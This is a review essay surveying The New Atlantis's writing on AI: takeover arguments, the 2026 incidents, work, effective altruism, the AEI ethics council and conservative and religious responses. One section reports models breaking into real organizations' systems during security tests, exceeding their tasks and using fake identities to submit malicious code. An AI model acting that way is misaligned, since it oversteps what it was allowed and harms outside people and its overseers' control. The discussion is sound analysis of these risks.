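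The analogy is weakest on the point Elkus stresses, because people had hands and did not need chimpanzees to carry out their plans. An AI that relies on human workers to keep the electricity on is in a much weaker position, at least until it has robots or people give it control. Alexander replies that Russell imagines thousands of AIs that nearly everybody uses for nearly everything, and that keeping them all in boxes is no more realistic than keeping electricity in a box. An AI used that widely would already have the access that Elkus expects it to struggle for.

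### What the 2026 incidents add

This argument was about hypothetical machines in 2023, but there is now some evidence from real ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models got into outside organizations' systems without permission during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. They were also running without the safeguards that released models carry. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN in August and The Indian Express in September.

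In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model also used fake identities to submit malicious code to GitHub, a site where programmers share software, as Arghire (2026) reported in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*.

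These cases count against Elkus's expectation that human error would obstruct the machine, because here it helped. Somebody misconfigured a test, and the people responsible were slow to notice what followed, since friction also slows the people who are supposed to be watching. One of the four break-ins happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August because its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had not included the right ones. The fake identities are a small, real example of the trickery in Ritchie's story.

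They are a long way from a takeover, though. The models were trying to complete an exercise set by their testers, which was to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security, "motivated reasoning" by the models, and their willingness to do harm for a narrow task, none of which involves a plan to gain power. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. Anthropic is judging its own product, but it has agreed to an investigation by METR, an outside evaluator.

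Getting into a company's computers is also much easier than holding on to power once governments have noticed. Elkus thinks a machine would fail at the second task, but nobody has tested this. Doomers, however, have long warned about systems that do harm in pursuit of a narrow goal, which requires no desire for power. Schulman's remark that he could not see a path from current systems to catastrophe now looks weaker than the rest of his essay, because the first steps on such a path are easier to picture, though the later ones are still guesswork.

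### Work, and the freedom to say no

The journal has turned to other concerns. Its Summer 2026 issue has an essay on what happens when work stops organizing people's lives and another on the right to ignore AI altogether. Neither essay treats extinction as the main problem.

In *The Big Drift*, published in The New Atlantis, the Florida writer and novella author Lawrence Lazarus describes AI changing work and daily life in five phases. He calls the piece a parable rather than a forecast, and says he isn't predicting mass unemployment. In the first phase, companies stop hiring beginners, and a 2027 graduate with strong grades sends out hundreds of applications and moves back in with her parents. In the second, AI agents take over whole workflows. In the third, a manager in his forties who oversees a team of twelve loses his job, and governments, which rely on taxes on wages, start to run short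 of money. In the fourth, people wear assistants that remember names and make plans for them, and feel lost when the devices fail. In the last, a woman in her thirties whom Lazarus describes as "drifting" lives on a basic income and lets her assistant fill the hours.

Lazarus's evidence only weakly supports his story. The payment company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI did the work of roughly 700 customer service agents, but by mid-2025 the company was hiring people again. Lazarus replies that what matters is that firms are finding out how few people they need. That is fair, but they may or may not find that they can manage with far fewer. He also cites a Finnish trial in which unemployed people who received a basic income reported better well-being and did not find significantly more work. This result does not show that people lose their purpose when they have money and no job, and if anything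 it suggests the opposite.

This worry is an old one at the journal. Lazarus applies Charles Rubin's fear about the idle humans in *R.U.R.* to office work, and his argument does not depend on a robot revolt or even a badly behaved machine.

In his New Atlantis essay *You Don't Have to Use AI*, the theologian Brad East addresses readers who feel they have no choice. He recommends "the Bartleby Option," named after the clerk in Herman Melville's story who answers every instruction with "I would prefer not to," but he does not say that anyone is wrong to use AI. East objects to the argument that people should use AI because its spread is inevitable. If the future is fixed, he says, nobody needs to help it along. When the political scientist Yascha Mounk compared a writer who had never used ChatGPT to a priest denouncing railways he had never ridden, East answered that railways did have drawbacks,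 and that people could see them without riding a train.

East is persuasive about private life. People who do not want a chatbot can do without one, though they give something up, as he admits people without smartphones do. Refusing is harder at work. Lazarus thinks competition makes AI "mandatory" for firms, and employees can hardly opt out of a system their employer has adopted. Leon Kass had the same worry about memory drugs. Bartleby's example is also not encouraging, since he ends up in prison, stops eating, and dies.

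Other pieces from 2026 raise similar concerns. In *How to Keep AI From Destroying Prosecution*, Andrews and McCants (2026) warn that AI is already eroding the human judgment that prosecution requires. In *AI's Builders Are Both Arrogant and Afraid*, Sargeant (2026) discusses a woman who likes her AI boyfriend because she can turn him off. The journal also published *Offloading Ourselves* (2026), an inquiry by a council at the American Enterprise Institute into staying human.

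These essays are in tension with Elkus's. He counted on people to obstruct a machine, while Lazarus describes people steadily handing over their decisions and finding that they can't easily take them back. If Lazarus is right, a hostile machine would meet less friction every year. East's refusers would supply some friction, but only if there were many of them.

### A more practical kind of doubt

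Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also doubt that AI will take over. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet. Such technologies have large effects, but these take a long time to arrive. After a method is invented, companies must build products with it and people must change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for decades, until they rearranged whole factories around production lines. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but this use made up between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours.

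Like Elkus, Narayanan and Kapoor separate intelligence from power, by which they mean the ability to change one's surroundings. People today are biologically almost the same as their distant ancestors but vastly more powerful, because they have better tools and knowledge. This answers Russell's argument about chimpanzees better than anything in Elkus's essay. Humans became dominant through technology, and AI is more technology for them to use. But this answer works only if AI remains a tool under human control, which is the point in dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor think audits, limited access and automatic shutoffs can maintain that control.

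Their doubt is partly conceptual, since they call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized," but it mostly concerns how organizations adopt machines. They do not ask whether a machine can feel hunger or mean what it says, nor do they use the journal's older objection that boosters and doomers share a false picture of the mind. A reader who believes the brain is a computer could accept nearly all of their argument.

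They also make testable predictions. One is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events. This prediction has held so far, but only narrowly. Ben Wilson reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots finished in a statistical tie in a general forecasting comparison that summer. In spring 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points per question.

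The cybersecurity incidents are a harder test of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative," meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the matter. One of their reasons is that companies try out a system on unimportant tasks before trusting it with important ones. They expect that a robot that stole paperclips because someone had told it to hurry would be shut down and redesigned at once. In the 2026 incidents, the harm happened during the trials, and in one case nobody noticed for months. Anthropic then changed its practices, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but testing protects the public only if the test is isolated from the rest of the world.

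Narayanan and Kapoor disagree most directly with Lazarus about work. They expect more and more jobs to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking the results, as factory workers came to oversee machines. Lazarus expects these supervisors to be among the first to lose their jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about job losses, inequality, surveillance and the concentration of power, and they rank these above AI takeover if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Better laws and institutions could in principle reduce all of those harms. The woman on a basic income in Lazarus's last phase has enough money, and her assistant does what she wants, so it is much less clear what a law could do for her.

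## How effective altruists, conservatives and religious writers have responded

Effective altruists are among the people who worry most about AI. In "Open Wallets, Empty Hearts," published in *The New Atlantis* in summer 2024, Ari Schulman asks how their movement for better charity became so strange. AI comes into the essay mainly through scandals. Yudkowsky had called in *Time* for global limits on AI development, backed by airstrikes on rogue data centers, and worries about AI safety had reportedly led OpenAI's board to fire its chief executive, Sam Altman. Schulman does not ask whether AI is dangerous, so a reader could accept his whole answer and still fear an AI takeover.

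### Mosquito nets, pencils and paper towels

Schulman praises the movement's conventional charity work. GiveWell, a group that rates charities by their results, estimates that saving a life with mosquito nets costs about $5,500 on average, and that the donations it has directed have saved 215,000 lives. "We should celebrate this work," he writes. He is more critical of the group houses, the $3,900 rationality workshops, and the manor house outside Oxford that a leading organization bought for £15 million. He calculates that the £15 million could have saved 3,458 people from malaria.

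Moderate effective altruists treat such things as peripheral. Schulman answers that their philosophy gives them no reason to be moderate, and he blames its founding example, the drowning child. In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer argued that distance makes no moral difference, so a child dying on the other side of the world has as strong a claim to be saved as a child drowning in front of us.

Schulman thinks nearness matters more than Singer allows, and he draws an analogy between charity and the making of a pencil. No central planner could manage all the work involved in making one, but prices coordinate thousands of people who each know a little. Schulman suggests that sympathy and guilt do the same job in charity, by alerting people to problems they can see and are well placed to fix. But the analogy fails for distant problems, because people mostly feel pity for those nearby, whereas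 a shortage can affect prices across the world. If a child with malaria has only poor neighbors, nobody with money is alerted, and GiveWell exists to fill that gap.

Friendship is a harder problem for Singer. People owe their friends things that they don't owe to strangers, and these obligations come from the relationship rather than from the friend's needs. An effective altruist can reply that friendships make the world happier, but raising the world's total happiness is the wrong reason to visit a sick friend.

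Schulman takes his last example from his colleague Samuel Matlack, who says people should pick up a paper towel from a public restroom floor even if somebody else dropped it. The benefit of removing one towel is close to zero. Schulman thinks the act matters because it shows faith in other people and encourages them to do the same. Effective altruists could count that encouragement as another good result, so this is the weakest of his objections.

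He then turns Singer's example against Singer. By his estimate, Elon Musk's companies have gained about $18 million in value for every hour Musk has worked, enough to save nearly one life per second at GiveWell's cost per life saved. A strictly impartial Musk should therefore leave the child in the pond and keep working. This is a good argument against anyone who thinks ethics is only impartial calculation. Most effective altruists would rescue the child, and Schulman objects that they would be drawing on some other moral source. He is probably right, but relying on more than one moral source is not a serious problem.

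### A few replies from effective altruists

Effective altruists who discussed the essay online were fairly polite about it. The reader who shared it thought it better informed than many critiques of the movement. Another agreed that much of the factual content was roughly correct, but found it unpersuasive as criticism and could not tell whether Schulman wanted people to donate to mosquito nets. That complaint is fair, because Schulman never explains how to divide money or time between helping distant people and helping those nearby. He praises the nets and says that people owe something to those suffering far away, but ends with a woman who spent years helping whoever crossed her path.

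A third reader took him to mean that such giving is good but not obligatory, and wrote a blog post recommending that people who share his doubts give cash directly to people in poorer countries or fund effective community organizations there. This answers the pencil problem better than a defense of spreadsheets would have, since people who receive cash can use their own knowledge of what they need.

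Few replies from effective altruists and rationalists are on record. Apart from this discussion, the main ones are Scott Aaronson's answer to Mark Halpern and some quarrels on the journal's blog around 2009 and 2010. The writers who have argued most fully against ideas like the journal's, such as Stuart Russell, were usually answering somebody else. There is no sign that Schulman's essay changed how effective altruists give or what they think about AI.

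### How Mills's proposal became a council

Many people share the journal's opinions but did not get them from it, so agreement is not evidence of influence. Citations, shared authors and adopted proposals are better evidence. The clearest case is a proposal by M. Anthony Mills, a science policy scholar, published online in November 2023 and in print in the Winter 2024 issue.

Mills's *A President's Council on Artificial Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, responds to a long executive order on AI that President Biden had issued the month before. Mills accepts that federal regulation has a role, but argues that regulators are equipped to ask whether a system is safe and whether an agency is using it fairly, not whether people should want what it offers. He proposes a White House council modeled on the one Leon Kass chaired for George W. Bush. It would advise rather than regulate, and would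 include philosophers and psychologists as well as people who build AI.

Mills did not expect such a council to agree. He admires how Kass's council handled cloning in 2002. All the members opposed cloning to produce children, but on cloning for medical research, seven favored allowing it and ten were against. The members then published their separate reasons. Mills also foresaw that some critics would call an AI council too powerful and others useless.

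The White House did not take up the idea, but the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, did. In February 2026 it launched a nineteen-member Council on AI Ethics, led by Mills. That summer The New Atlantis published the council's founding document, "Offloading Ourselves," with an editor's note that traces the council to Mills's article.

This counts as influence, but it is limited because the man who made the proposal also carried it out. Mills directs the center at the institute that runs the council. At least four of the nineteen members have edited or written for the journal: Mills, Schulman, Yuval Levin and Christine Rosen. Kass is a senior fellow emeritus at the institute. On the web page that introduces Boyd's *Off-Loading Ourselves*, the council credits Bush's council as its inspiration and mentions the journal only as Schulman's employer. The journal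 made the idea public, but it may not have needed to persuade anyone outside its own circle.

Brian Boyd, the main author, is a Catholic theologian and the U.S. faith liaison for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI. Some people who fear an AI takeover now see conservatives as promising allies, since both groups object to unaccountable rule by Silicon Valley, and Boyd already works among both.

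### What "Offloading Ourselves" argues

Boyd, who had help from Bill Drexel and Matt Elmore, thinks most ethics committees start in the wrong place. He argues that people should ask "Who are we, and who do we hope to become?" before they ask what to do about AI. He starts from ordinary unease, such as the discomfort of learning that a pastor's sermon came from a chatbot. This is the method of Kass, who had argued about human cloning that repugnance can contain some wisdom. Boyd allows that such feelings "may provoke more than they prove."

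The central argument in The New Atlantis is that people become what they repeatedly do. On any busy day, it makes sense to let a machine draft the sermon, remember the route or answer the lonely relative, and the benefit is immediate. The loss of skill, memory or patience is too gradual to notice in any single decision, so a person can make many reasonable choices and still become someone they never meant to be.

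Boyd's evidence for this is suggestive rather than strong. He cites research in which people who depend on GPS had less gray matter in a part of the brain that helps with memory. He also cites an Anthropic study of 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week. The researchers saw a potential for "severe disempowerment," in which someone's judgment is fundamentally compromised, in one of every few thousand conversations, and found mild cases in about one in 60. Those rates are low, but so many people use chatbots that even a rare problem affects many of them. The findings don't show that the harm builds up over years, which Boyd's argument requires.

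Boyd is at his best when he compares two stories about control over one's own life. Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old prisoner in Louisiana, was preparing for a parole hearing when officials told him that a computer score had made him ineligible, despite his clean disciplinary record. Hannah Alice Simon, a blind student at Notre Dame, uses ChatGPT to make math problems that work with her screen reader, and uses another app to describe what is in front of her phone's camera. She says AI has increased her dignity. Boyd is a little uneasy about machines replacing the kindness of friends, but he admits it would seem churlish to reject the trade. Alexander's case is really about the people who made the score final, since the scoring system was simple and, as Boyd acknowledges, not much like modern AI.

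Boyd's discussion of care borrows an image from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who compared the false warmth of bureaucracies to the plastic flowers in a hospital room. In one study, evaluators rated 45 percent of ChatGPT's answers to medical questions as empathetic, compared with 4.6 percent of doctors' answers. Boyd asks whether this means that AI is faking concern or that doctors have stopped showing any. Both could be true, and patients who feel better informed may not mind either way.

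Extinction comes up only near the end. In 2023 Mills had referred to the "outlandish and sci-fi-like scenarios" of technological apocalypse. Boyd is more worried. He says that superintelligence raises unprecedented ethical issues and that some leading builders of AI openly want a superior intelligence to replace humanity. Charles Rubin made the same charge in 2003, though Boyd's main example is Altman's enthusiasm for merging people with machines. Boyd adds that the AI "would not even need to bother killing us," because it could nudge enough people into living alone and childless. He also borrows the phrase "gradual disempowerment" from writers on AI risk, so they have had some influence on the journal on this subject.

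The few responses have been friendly. In The Hastings Center's *Don't Settle for Plastic Flowers*, the bioethics scholar Nancy Berlinger calls the document useful and free of jargon. She discloses that Boyd had invited her to comment on a draft, so she is not a fully independent judge. She also says she remembered Kass's council mainly for its fights over cloning and stem cells until she asked Google's Gemini about its other reports. Offloading memory in this way seems to have left her better informed.

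The Catholic press covered the council's launch, months before the journal printed the document. *Council on AI ethics formed to balance innovation with human dignity* (Gervasini, 2026) quotes Mills as saying he did not want to "forge artificial consensus." Boyd told the audience that explaining human nature was a job for traditions, not an AI ethics committee. This view is more modest than Kass's approach, but it leaves the council without an agreed way to decide which feelings of unease are wise. Neither Berlinger nor Gervasini mentions *The New Atlantis*.

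### The alliance with technology investors

While Mills was looking for a place to hold a debate about ends, other conservatives were deciding whether to trust the technology industry. In February 2025 The New Atlantis cohosted an event at the American Enterprise Institute where Katherine Boyle, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, proposed an alliance between technology companies and the family against the state, which she called their common enemy. She argued that technology could help parents work from home, make education cheaper, and give every child an "infinitely patient" AI tutor.

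Schulman asked Boyle on stage whether social conservatives had been wrong to see technology companies as the villain. She answered that conservatives worried too much about digital products and too little about biological ones, for which she blamed the biotech industry rather than Silicon Valley.

The journal then invited four replies. Rosen's, *Look at what technologists do, not what they say*, is hostile. Boyle had praised Etsy, the online marketplace for crafts, as a way for mothers to earn money at home. Rosen answers that the average Etsy seller makes less than $3,000 a year. She adds that Boyle's firm invested $150 million in Roblox, a gaming platform where almost half the users are 13 or under. She also objects that the case for AI tutors relies on research into the benefits of one-on-one teaching by humans. This is a fair point about the evidence, though it does not show that AI tutors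 fail.

A year later John Ehrett, a conservative writer, said the alliance was over in The New Atlantis' *The Tech–Trad Alliance*. Borrowing the economist Thomas Sowell's idea of a "constrained vision", he says conservatives see a person as a limited creature with a body, a family and a home, while AI's promoters see those limits as problems to solve. Ehrett therefore thinks the break was inevitable. He complains that the Trump administration has repeatedly tried to stop states from regulating AI, and that its race with China has no end point.

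Ehrett tells of an investor who promised that AI would bring a flood of small businesses. When Ehrett chased him down a hallway to ask what kind, the investor looked puzzled for a moment, then said he meant AI replacements for call centers. Ehrett thought of a single mother who would lose her call center job.

This is only one conversation, and it is easy to call an outcome "inevitable" in hindsight. But the essay is useful evidence about influence because Ehrett reports that family-friendly AI policy is "mostly off the table." The journal was one venue for the argument for the alliance, and it also printed objections. By its own writer's account, the government mostly ignored those objections and the people who made them.

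Boyle also had critics on the other side of politics. *Tech Elites vs. Government*, published in The Nerd Reich, a newsletter hostile to Silicon Valley's political ambitions, dismissed her speech as "anti-government pablum." Rosen disliked the speech too, but that isn't evidence that either critic influenced the other.

### Religious conservatives who disagree

Religious conservatives do not have a single view of AI, even within one magazine. R. R. Reno, the editor of *First Things*, a journal of religion and public life, argued there for a coalition of technologists and social conservatives in *A New Fusionism*. According to Religion Watch's *Uneasy marriage between high-tech and religious traditionalism?* (2025), he also wrote about the trade-offs for believers who join forces with men like Musk, who hope to overcome matter through technology.

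First Things' *AI as Liberation*, the most cheerful contribution, responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It predicts that AI will take prestige and income from doctors, lawyers and other high achievers who have measured their worth by their careers, and that many of them will then look for meaning in religion, which no machine can practice for them. The essay quotes the Israeli computer scientist Moshe Koppel, who says that prayer and the Sabbath work because people have to take part themselves.

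A religious revival among unemployed lawyers might happen, but it does not answer Yudkowsky and Soares, because it would not prevent a future superintelligence from killing everyone, as they argue it would. The essay also describes their argument as one about machines that already exist. The hope for a revival is nearly the opposite of Lawrence Lazarus's fear in *The New Atlantis* that people without work will drift, and neither writer has much evidence about what people would do.

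*Romancing the Machine* (Peter 2026), published in the same magazine, describes AI researchers as a kind of enchanted sect. A researcher at Anthropic told a friend of his that Claude was "about 30 percent conscious." Peter replies that statistical inference cannot produce an intellect, even a partial one. He also says that OpenAI's chief scientist once burned an effigy of a badly behaved AI at a company gathering. Schulman had likewise compared effective altruism to a cult, and Peter's view of the mind would suit many of the journal's writers. These similarities don't show influence, because both men could have picked up the comparison from many other critics of Silicon Valley.

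The same caution applies to statements on AI from the Vatican and evangelical groups. Christians have written about human dignity for centuries, so sharing that concern with the journal does not establish a connection. A citation would be evidence of one, but it is unclear whether any of these statements cites the journal.

Brad Littlejohn, a Protestant scholar of Christian ethics, is a firmer link between the journal and evangelical readers because he writes for both The New Atlantis and *WORLD*, an evangelical magazine. He wrote "Stop Hacking Humans" for The New Atlantis in January 2025, calling for technology that heals people instead of finding shortcuts around their nature. In *The right's looming war over AI*, he told *WORLD* readers that conservatives would be watching the Trump administration for signs of a commitment to "secure our human future."

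Two days after Littlejohn's essay "Stop Hacking Humans" offered "a new agenda," more than two dozen conservative leaders signed a statement called "The Future for the Family: A New Technology Agenda for the Right." WORLD Opinions' *The family and technology* (2025) welcomed the statement as the start of a new era in conservative thinking about technology. The timing suggests some contact between the two projects, but the essay appeared too late to have inspired the statement.
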